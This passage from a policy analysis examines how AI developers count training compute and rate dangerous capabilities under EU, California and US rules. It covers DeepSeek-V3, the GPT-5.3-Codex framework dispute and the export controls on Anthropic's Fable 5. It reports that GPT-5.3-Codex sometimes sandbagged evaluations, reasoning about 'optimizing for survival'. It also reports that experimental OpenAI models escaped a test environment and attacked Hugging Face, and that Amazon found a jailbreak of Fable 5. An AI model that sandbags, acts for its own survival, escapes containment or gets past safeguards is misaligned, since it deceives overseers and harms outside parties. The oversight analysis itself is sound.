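DeepSeek-V3 is a good test case for these methods because its developer published all the necessary numbers. According to DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report, the model has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a third of the EU's line. Mistakenly using the total parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the line.

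DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million hours (about 10^10 seconds) of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips, which can be used to check the formula's estimate. The H800's peak rate is about 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training, so the reported hours would yield at most 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula's estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is about 33% of this maximum.

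A third of peak speed is ordinary for a large training run, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The European Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples. At that rate, DeepSeek's chip-hours would give about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still half the 10^25 line. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, for which the chip's peak speed is about twice as high, so it used closer to 17% of that peak. That is low but believable for a method that few others had tried at this scale.

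The check shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, but a company that invented its figures would presumably make them consistent too. Anyone can count the parameters because DeepSeek published the weights, but only the company has reported the token count and chip-hours. To reach 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek would have had to train on about 45 trillion tokens, three times the number it reported. Outsiders can make similar estimates for other models, usually with more guesswork.

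DeepSeek calculated the cost from the same chip-hours, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. It stated in its report that this covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments on the design, methods and data. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of buying chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $61 million at an illustrative price of $30,000 each.

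Casper and colleagues particularly emphasized another omission, the cost of the DeepSeek-R1 model that helped to teach V3. This criticism looks weaker now. In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that the training that turned a V3 base model into R1 cost about $294,000, which would add only 5% to the V3 figure. However, V3's teacher was one of a series of R1 models and may not be the one described in *Nature*, so its cost is unknown. The larger omissions are probably the research, failed experiments and staff.

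Some critics tried to estimate what the whole company had spent. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion, based on the price of roughly 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips that it believed DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. The estimate is nearly 300 times the V3 figure because it covers the cost of owning equipment that served many models and a trading business, while the V3 figure covers only renting chips for a single successful run. Much of the public discussion used the V3 figure, but an investor asking what it would take to compete with DeepSeek needed something closer to the SemiAnalysis estimate.

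US export controls sharpened the dispute. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of Nvidia's best AI chips. Nvidia then designed the H800, with slower connections between chips, to stay within the rules, and a year later the United States restricted that chip too. If DeepSeek had built a leading model with a small number of H800s, the controls seemed to be achieving little. But Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said in a television interview in January 2025 that he understood DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, a banned chip, and couldn't talk about them because of the controls. He gave no proof, and Nvidia described DeepSeek's work as compliant with the export rules.

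A company with smuggled chips would have a strong reason to understate its compute because of American export law, not the AI Act. But the reported number of H800s was enough to do V3's reported training in about two months, without any hidden chips. If DeepSeek did own banned chips, it more likely used them for the research that it openly excluded from its cost figure. The EU threshold also gave DeepSeek little motive to understate compute, since V3 was well below it and came out more than seven months before the EU's duties began. The claim that DeepSeek hid chips is an inference that the arithmetic neither supports nor rules out.

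### Seven principles for counting

Casper and colleagues used the V3 figure to argue that regulators need an accounting standard before they rely on thresholds, and proposed seven principles for one. They published the proposal before the Commission issued its guidelines and did not write it for any particular law. The table compares each principle with the European approach.

| Principle | The ambiguity it addresses | The EU's approach |
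|---|---|---|
| 1. Count everything spent on the project | Whether to include data preparation, teacher models and abandoned versions | Counts private synthetic data; leaves out parent models and failed experiments |
| 2. Leave out open resources from others | Whether a free model or dataset brings its past compute with it | Leaves out the generation of public synthetic data; counts the training behind reused parameters |
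| 3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Whether safety work should push a model over the line | Leaves out evaluations and adversarial tests |
| 4. Allow reasonable estimates | What to do when exact records don't exist | Accepts an error of up to 30% |
| 5. Require an itemised report that others can audit | How to check the developer's choices | Requires the total and a description of the method |
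| 6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | How to catch a developer who lowers one by raising the other | Presumption rests on compute alone |
| 7. Update the rules regularly | How to keep up with new training methods | Commission can change the threshold and is reviewing it |

The largest disagreement is over the first principle. Casper and colleagues would include the compute used to train a teacher model because the new model's abilities partly come from that training, but the Commission leaves it out. Reusing or distilling existing models weakens the link between compute and capability, so under the Commission's method a model can gain abilities from another model while the compute that produced them is not counted. The Commission's choice has a practical advantage, however, because if every small model's total included its parent's compute, a company that had once trained a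 very large model would have to notify the Commission about nearly every model it later distilled from that one, including models too weak to cause concern.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, which is less than the Commission counts. They argued that the research linking compute to performance was about pre-training, and that developers repeat later adjustments too often to measure each one. They also considered those adjustments too small to matter, usually around 1% of pre-training compute and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. But an extra 14% would lift a model from 9 × 10^24 to just over 10^25 FLOP, which would put it above the EU's threshold. Developers have also put much more compute into the later stages since then, especially to train reasoning models, so counting only pre-training would miss a growing share of training compute.

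Casper and colleagues anticipated the loophole in the synthetic-data example. A developer could publish part of its own work, such as a half-finished model, and then leave the compute behind it out of the count because the resource is open. They suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for instance within six months. The Commission closes this loophole for model parameters by counting the compute used to train them, but its exemption for public synthetic data has no exception for data the developer released itself.

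The third principle also needs checks, because much safety work makes a model more useful too. Casper and colleagues would require developers to justify each exemption in writing. Their fifth principle calls for an itemised report, similar to company accounts, in which developers could do this. For the second row of the synthetic-data table, such a report would show an auditor that the developer had left out nine-tenths of the data it generated, which the total of 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP would not reveal.

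The case for a separate cost threshold is that compute and cost can move in opposite directions. A developer could stay under a compute threshold by buying expensive text from human experts, which takes no computing, instead of generating cheap text with a model, which takes a lot. A cost threshold would catch this. But DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure shows that cost is at least as hard to define as compute, so a cost threshold would lead to its own arguments about rent, salaries and failed experiments.

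Casper and colleagues would like the threshold updated every three or six months. The EU moves more slowly. The JRC, the Commission's research service, coordinated outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025 to advise on classifying models, and one of the six resulting reports was about compute thresholds (JRC, 2025). In May 2026, the Commission's web page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the 10^25 figure as under review. Frequent changes would also cause problems, since developers plan large training runs months ahead and need to know which rules will apply.

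### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5: more capable with less compute

Even an exact count of training compute may not show how capable a model is. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 make a useful comparison because OpenAI released them less than six months apart. In September 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimated that GPT-5, the stronger model, took less compute to train.

Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had shifted its effort from pre-training to later training. GPT-4.5 came from an enormous pre-training run, but by the time of GPT-5, OpenAI had learned that it could gain more per unit of compute by training a smaller model to reason through problems after pre-training. Scaling up that later stage takes time, because researchers need suitable problems and many experiments, so OpenAI had not yet expanded it enough for GPT-5 to use more total training compute than GPT-4.5.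 Epoch expected the reversal to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

The finding is an estimate, since OpenAI has published no training total for either model. It may also depend on how training compute is counted. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a large amount of private text that it had generated with other models, the Commission's rules would add the compute used to generate that text to GPT-5's total, which would shrink the gap between the two models.

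If Epoch is right, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 despite being the stronger model. This matters little for the EU's presumption, which would cover both models because both probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP. It could matter at 10^26 FLOP, the threshold that California uses and China has proposed. If that threshold fell between the two models' totals, it would cover GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, even if OpenAI understated nothing.

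The Commission also calls compute an imperfect proxy, but values it because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. Compute quite reliably distinguishes a model trained with 10^25 FLOP from one trained with 10^23, but it is much less useful for ranking the leading models. Developers have the most to gain from a favourable count when their models are close to a threshold.

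## California's SB 53 and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, uses training compute only to decide which developers it covers. Those developers' duties depend largely on documents they write themselves. A company that breaks its own safety framework now risks a fine as well as embarrassment, so the framework's wording and the rating the company gives each model under it matter more than before. The first public dispute of this kind began within six weeks of the law taking effect and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model.

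### How SB 53 makes a company's framework binding

A developer falls under the law once it has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by counting only pre-training. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks.

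The law defines those risks as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026). Companies may have planned for much larger harms. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, concerns harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, although OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

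When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report on it. In its report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators.

The ban on misleading statements is the part of the law most relevant to understatement. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and bars large ones from making such statements about whether they followed their frameworks. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer may therefore escape a penalty for wrongly ruling out a dangerous ability after weak tests if its staff sincerely believed in those tests.

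Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue just over $500 million, one violation could cost up to 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. The law also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. This group is narrow, but its members know how the company tested a model and what the results looked like before the system card was written.

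SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to confirm a rating before release. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. That office will examine developers' claims on an ongoing basis, though the developers will still run most of the tests.

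### A "High" rating as a precaution

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out.

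The rating was based on three tests, each tied to a skill that serious past attacks had required. On professional-level hacking exercises, the model only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, which asks a model to break into real web applications, it succeeded 90% of the time, up from 87%. The clearest gain was on OpenAI's Cyber Range, a set of attacks on simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor.

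OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it judged the model's performance too inconsistent. It tested consistency by running 34 of CVE-Bench's challenges three times each. If this test led OpenAI to classify GPT-5.3-Codex differently, the two models differed by only about three attempts out of 102. OpenAI also considered other evidence, but a margin that small could decide whether a company takes on legal duties.

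Outside test results suggest the rating was cautious. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex did better than its predecessor on simulated network attacks (86% vs. 68%) and slightly worse on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (72% vs. 75%). It solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of long, multi-stage operations.

The rating also had a commercial cost. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of release that OpenAI had held back full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale, and limited sensitive uses to a programme for vetted security professionals.

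### The complaint and OpenAI's reply

Those limits were meant to stop customers from misusing the model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained about a different set of safeguards, which protect against the model's own behavior when a company uses it widely among its staff. Fortune (2026) later described them as meant to catch a model that acts deceptively or hides its true capabilities. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework required these safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. If so, OpenAI broke a promise that SB 53 made binding.

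OpenAI replied that its framework was meant to require safeguards of that standard only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. Its reply did not rely on the model falling below 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI also did not claim to have such safeguards in place. In the system card, it wrote that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against these risks.

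OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could imply that the cyber rating alone was enough. It said it had noticed the problem recently and would correct later versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and the Midas Project said OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release.

OpenAI's reading makes sense as a theory of risk. A model trying to sabotage its developer's research would need to know how to break into computers and also be able to pursue a plan for a long time without supervision. OpenAI also published the framework in April 2025, before SB 53 became law, and its staff may not have drafted it with a court in mind. The timing is awkward, however, because OpenAI announced the narrower reading just as a model triggered the requirement for the first time.

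The evidence about the model's autonomy is limited. OpenAI relied on proxy tests such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged having no robust evaluation of long-range autonomy and no settled threshold for it.

Some results in the same system card suggest the opposite. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested better long-horizon autonomy. Neither finding shows that the model could carry out a hidden plan of its own, because people assigned the tasks. But without a threshold, it is hard to say what result would have changed OpenAI's assessment.

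OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the two capabilities differently. It assumed the model had High cyber ability because it could not rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had not seen enough evidence of it. If it had applied the cautious standard to both, it would probably have had to provide the disputed safeguards.

It is documented that OpenAI had no safeguards that met the disputed standard and that it relied on proxies to rule out high autonomy. Critics infer that OpenAI broke its framework, and therefore the law. OpenAI may have judged the model's autonomy low to avoid the safeguard requirement, but nobody has produced evidence of that motive. A badly drafted sentence and an honest judgement would also explain the facts.

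### What California did

In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has not announced a penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex.

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some experts again asked whether OpenAI had put its safeguards for internal use in place, according to Fortune. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena around the end of September. His department was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

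California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own policies and of misleading the public about its safeguards. These allegations resemble breaches of SB 53, but the complaint's cover page cites older, more general state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those remedies go well beyond SB 53's fines. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

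The attack shows that a developer's own use of its models can cause harm outside the company, which is the danger the disputed safeguards address. It involved later, experimental models, so it doesn't prove the Midas Project right about GPT-5.3-Codex. The lawsuit also means that a vague framework may not protect a company from liability, because the state can still take action over what the company told the public.

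### The cost of caution and precision

SB 53 gives developers a reason to avoid high ratings. If OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex just below High, the Midas Project would have had no complaint about missing safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* had given an earlier model such a rating in November 2025, describing it as very capable in cybersecurity but below High. That rating may well have been correct. OpenAI faced the complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex partly because it was willing to assume the worst about the model.

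Precise promises have a similar disadvantage for developers. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher based on the Midas Project's monitoring, reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said that the limit did not apply to a coding model. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. A single score just inside a limit is not evidence of manipulation. But the numerical limit let outsiders check both releases, and xAI would have avoided the criticism if its promise had been vaguer.

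Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. This limited its legal exposure without requiring it to delete the more detailed promises in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than that policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic had reason to keep the two documents separate, since a company that turns every voluntary goal into a legal duty will probably set fewer goals. But California would find the more informative document harder to enforce.

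Precautionary ratings are the best evidence against the claim that developers understate danger, because a company determined to keep its ratings low would not issue them. OpenAI accepted limits on sales of GPT-5.3-Codex without being sure they were needed, and in September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the level above High. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model required them.

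The reply is weaker where safeguards are not ready. OpenAI had spent months preparing its protections against misuse before it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High, so the cautious rating did not stop the release, but a cautious judgement about autonomy might have. This is only one case, but it is a reason to look at how a developer handles uncertainty when the safer answer would delay a product.

### What the rule-outs of 2025 rested on

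The same weakness had appeared a year earlier in other rule-outs. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compared what three developers said about dangerous abilities with the results they published. Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the companies rarely explained why their results, which often looked strong, meant a model was safe. The table gives his findings on biological weapons.

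| Model | Developer's claim | Results shown | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Close to giving novices meaningful help, but not there yet | Strong score on one test; matched or beat human experts on three others | Why these scores fell short of the threshold, and what score would cross it |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Did not consistently or completely help with the key difficult stages | Six multiple-choice tests | Any comparison with people, and what would change the conclusion |
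| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | Below the level requiring stronger safeguards | Several tests, many with stated thresholds | What most thresholds meant, and which tests decided the rating |

Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, the model it had released with stronger safeguards. Stein-Perlman noted that a model can be weaker than a dangerous model and still be dangerous.

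He found similar gaps in cybersecurity. OpenAI said its models did not solve professional hacking exercises often enough to count as dangerous, but it did not say what rate would, and its deep research model solved 70% of them. Google's scores were low enough to make its claim plausible, though it did not publish its threshold either.

Stein-Perlman also argued that poor elicitation made some scores too low. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had got 0.51 from an older version. Anthropic warned that the figures weren't directly comparable. Meta's results on one group of cyber tests rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers repeated the tests with better methods. Stein-Perlman thought that Meta's model wasn't dangerous but that the tests meant to prove this were worthless.

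A reported score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. If a model solves a task 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A developer can therefore report 10% or 65% for the same model, and the higher figure is more relevant when a user can try repeatedly and recognise a correct answer. The score on Google's one test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when Google recalculated it to allow several attempts.

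Stein-Perlman described his elicitation examples as cherry-picked, because companies published too little for a systematic study. The examples show that serious underestimates happened, but not how often. A high test score can also overstate what a model can do, since answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. That is a reason for developers to explain how they get from a score to a rating, which was the easiest of Stein-Perlman's requests to meet.

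### System cards in 2026

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex partly meets that request. It sets out the three skills that a dangerous cyber model would need, explains why earlier models fell short, and describes strong scores on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. In the biology section, OpenAI says that it counts refusals as successes when judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusals do not hide the model's capabilities.

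The improvement is uneven. OpenAI also ruled out High ability in AI self-improvement, a level it defines as equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. It supports this conclusion with one sentence citing two sets of tests. The model performed about as well as its predecessor on one and slightly worse on the other, but OpenAI does not explain how those scores compare with such an engineer's work. OpenAI did not have a good test of long-range autonomy to report.

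A model can make rule-outs less reliable without its developer doing anything. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on biology and chemistry questions. In some cases its written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. OpenAI already treated the model as High in biology, so the sandbagging did not change that rating, but it could distort the rating of a model closer to the threshold.

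A developer can also apply an old evaluation to a new model. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for hard reasoning problems. The update scored 84.6% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when performance rises materially. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had done further safety tests. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's first answer may have been accurate, because extra computing time can raise a model's score substantially. Even so, users had no published results for the system they were using.

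### Moving the line

A developer can avoid a duty by changing its framework instead of understating its model's capabilities. SB 53 allows this as long as the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. OpenAI could have clarified the framework's wording before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex and avoided most of the dispute. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* points out that OpenAI had revised the framework at a convenient time before, publishing the version now in dispute right before it released o3.

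Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause if a model reached a dangerous level before the matching safeguards were ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. Karnofsky did not believe that this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

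Karnofsky's statement is unusually direct evidence of the motive for understatement, since it comes from inside a company that had to make these ratings. It does not show that Anthropic understated anything. His argument also supports the change, because a company that no longer has to stop work can admit more freely that its model is dangerous, although the admission then commits the company to less.

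Other clauses tie a company's safeguards to its competitors' behaviour. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks considered risk relative to rival models, some explicitly and others implicitly. OpenAI's framework lets it reduce safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical ability and no comparable protections. OpenAI says it would do so only if this did not meaningfully increase overall risk, and that it would stay more protective than the competitor and announce the change.

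The rationale for the clause is that safeguarding a model may achieve little if anyone can already use an equally dangerous one without safeguards. But to rely on the clause, a company has to judge the abilities of the competitor's model, the quality of that model's safeguards, and the effect of relaxing its own safeguards. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably, since developers struggle to assess even their own models and competitors keep some safeguards private. They add that some harms grow with the number of users, and that several small relaxations could add up to a large one.

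These clauses also give a developer a reason to overestimate a competitor's model. The main evidence available may be the competitor's launch announcement, which is written to impress customers. A developer that accepts those claims can use them to justify weaker safeguards without changing what it says about its own model.

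## US export controls on Claude Fable 5, and the OpenAI releases that followed

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by name, three days after their release. Anthropic had said publicly since April that its newest models were unusually good at hacking, so other developers could take the restrictions as a warning to say less about their own models. OpenAI previewed its next model two weeks later, and a newsletter joked that holding back had become the best strategy. But in August, OpenAI said it might have built a model dangerous enough for its highest cyber rating.

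### A warning in April and an order in June

When Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April, it said the model was too good at hacking to release immediately. It gave access to a handful of organisations, mostly US technology companies, so they could patch weaknesses in essential systems, according to CNA's *Why the US government shut down Anthropic’s latest Claude AI model*. Anthropic calls the programme Project Glasswing. The announcement emphasised the model's capabilities rather than understating them, and it probably impressed customers as well as alarming officials.

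Anthropic was already on bad terms with the Trump administration. The two had argued over AI regulation and chip exports, and then Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to CNA, the Defense Department threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would have required military contractors to cut ties with it.

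On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could make the United States less competitive, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide what test result makes a model a "covered frontier model".

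The agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement for such models. A developer could ask officials whether a model in development qualified. It could then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

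This arrangement leaves less room for understatement than the European and Californian rules, because the government runs the tests itself. Developers can't easily build a model to score just below the threshold if they don't know what the classified tests contain, but they can avoid the designation by not volunteering the model.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to Glasswing partners for defensive work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5, the public version, sends the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model.

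The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It was an "is-informed letter", a notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

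Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, called a deemed export, even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking users abroad and would have had to know every user's nationality. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check this in real time and that the order took effect immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that night.

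The practical explanation is convincing, though Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a shutdown may also serve a political purpose. A company that wants a rule reversed benefits when every customer is affected by it.

The directive's legal basis was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its powers.

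The June letter named two products and cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain them, but it set no numerical threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule would at least have given developers a compute figure to measure against. The classified tests in the executive order could not provide a threshold either, because the agencies had until 1 August to create them. Mayer Brown suggested that the department could later publish technical parameters so that developers would know which models concerned it.

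Because the controls had no numerical threshold, Anthropic could not have avoided them by training a slightly smaller model or slightly lowering a test score, and an outside observer could not look for models bunched just below a cutoff. A developer worried about a similar letter could only try to attract less attention or to reassure officials about its safeguards.

### The Amazon report

Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the administration about it, according to Reddie. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic as well as a competitor.

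Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known.

By the end of June, Anthropic had tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5.

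Anthropic explained the safeguards' failure by saying that it sets them to block many harmless requests, as a safety margin around the harmful ones, and that the Amazon technique got into this margin without reaching anything dangerous. The company had a clear incentive to describe the jailbreak as minor, but Amazon or the government could check its comparison by giving the same code to the same models.

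A senior administration official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's reaction to concerns about Fable 5, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Press reports summarised by Mayer Brown made the jailbreak sound more serious than Anthropic did, describing access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attack code.

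The two sides disagreed about how bad the jailbreak was and how well Anthropic had handled it. Neither said that the company's published claims about its models had caused the controls.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The controls had lasted 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access on 1 July.

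Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects forbidden requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for official tests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the department's decision to these commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

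### Did Anthropic's claims invite the controls?

The timing suggests that the claims alone did not prompt the controls. Anthropic made its most alarming statement in April, and Glasswing partners then used Mythos for two months without a licence requirement. The department acted only after the public release and Amazon's warning.

Anthropic didn't play down its model to get the controls lifted. On the day the department withdrew them, the company wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws "more effectively than any other model". Anthropic had changed its safeguards and its promises to the government, but the underlying model and the company's claims about it stayed much the same.

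Capability still mattered. If Anthropic's tests were right, GPT-5.5 could do everything in the Amazon report, yet the letter covered only Anthropic's models. Officials were presumably worried about what other capabilities a user might reach by getting past Fable 5's safeguards. The letter also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had never offered to the public, and a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards doesn't explain why.

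It is harder to say whether officials were reacting to the model's real abilities or to Anthropic's description of them. A quieter announcement might have drawn less political attention, but it probably would not have helped much, because the government had other sources of information about the model. US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, according to Anthropic, and the company had been working with several agencies on the executive order.

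Amazon's report preceded the letter, and the controls ended after Anthropic changed its safeguards; both facts are documented. It is reasonable to infer that the April claims made officials more willing to act. The administration's existing quarrel with Anthropic may have led it to treat the company more harshly than it would have treated another, but the published accounts don't establish this.

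If governments decide whether to step in based on the state of a model's safeguards, developers have a motive to understate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed a common severity scale and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. This would make it harder for a company to dismiss a serious jailbreak as minor, provided someone other than the company did the scoring.

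Anthropic went more than two weeks without its newest public product, which it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Other developers may have drawn the simpler lesson that this could happen to them, a reasonable fear even if they misunderstood the cause.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and a joke about sandbagging

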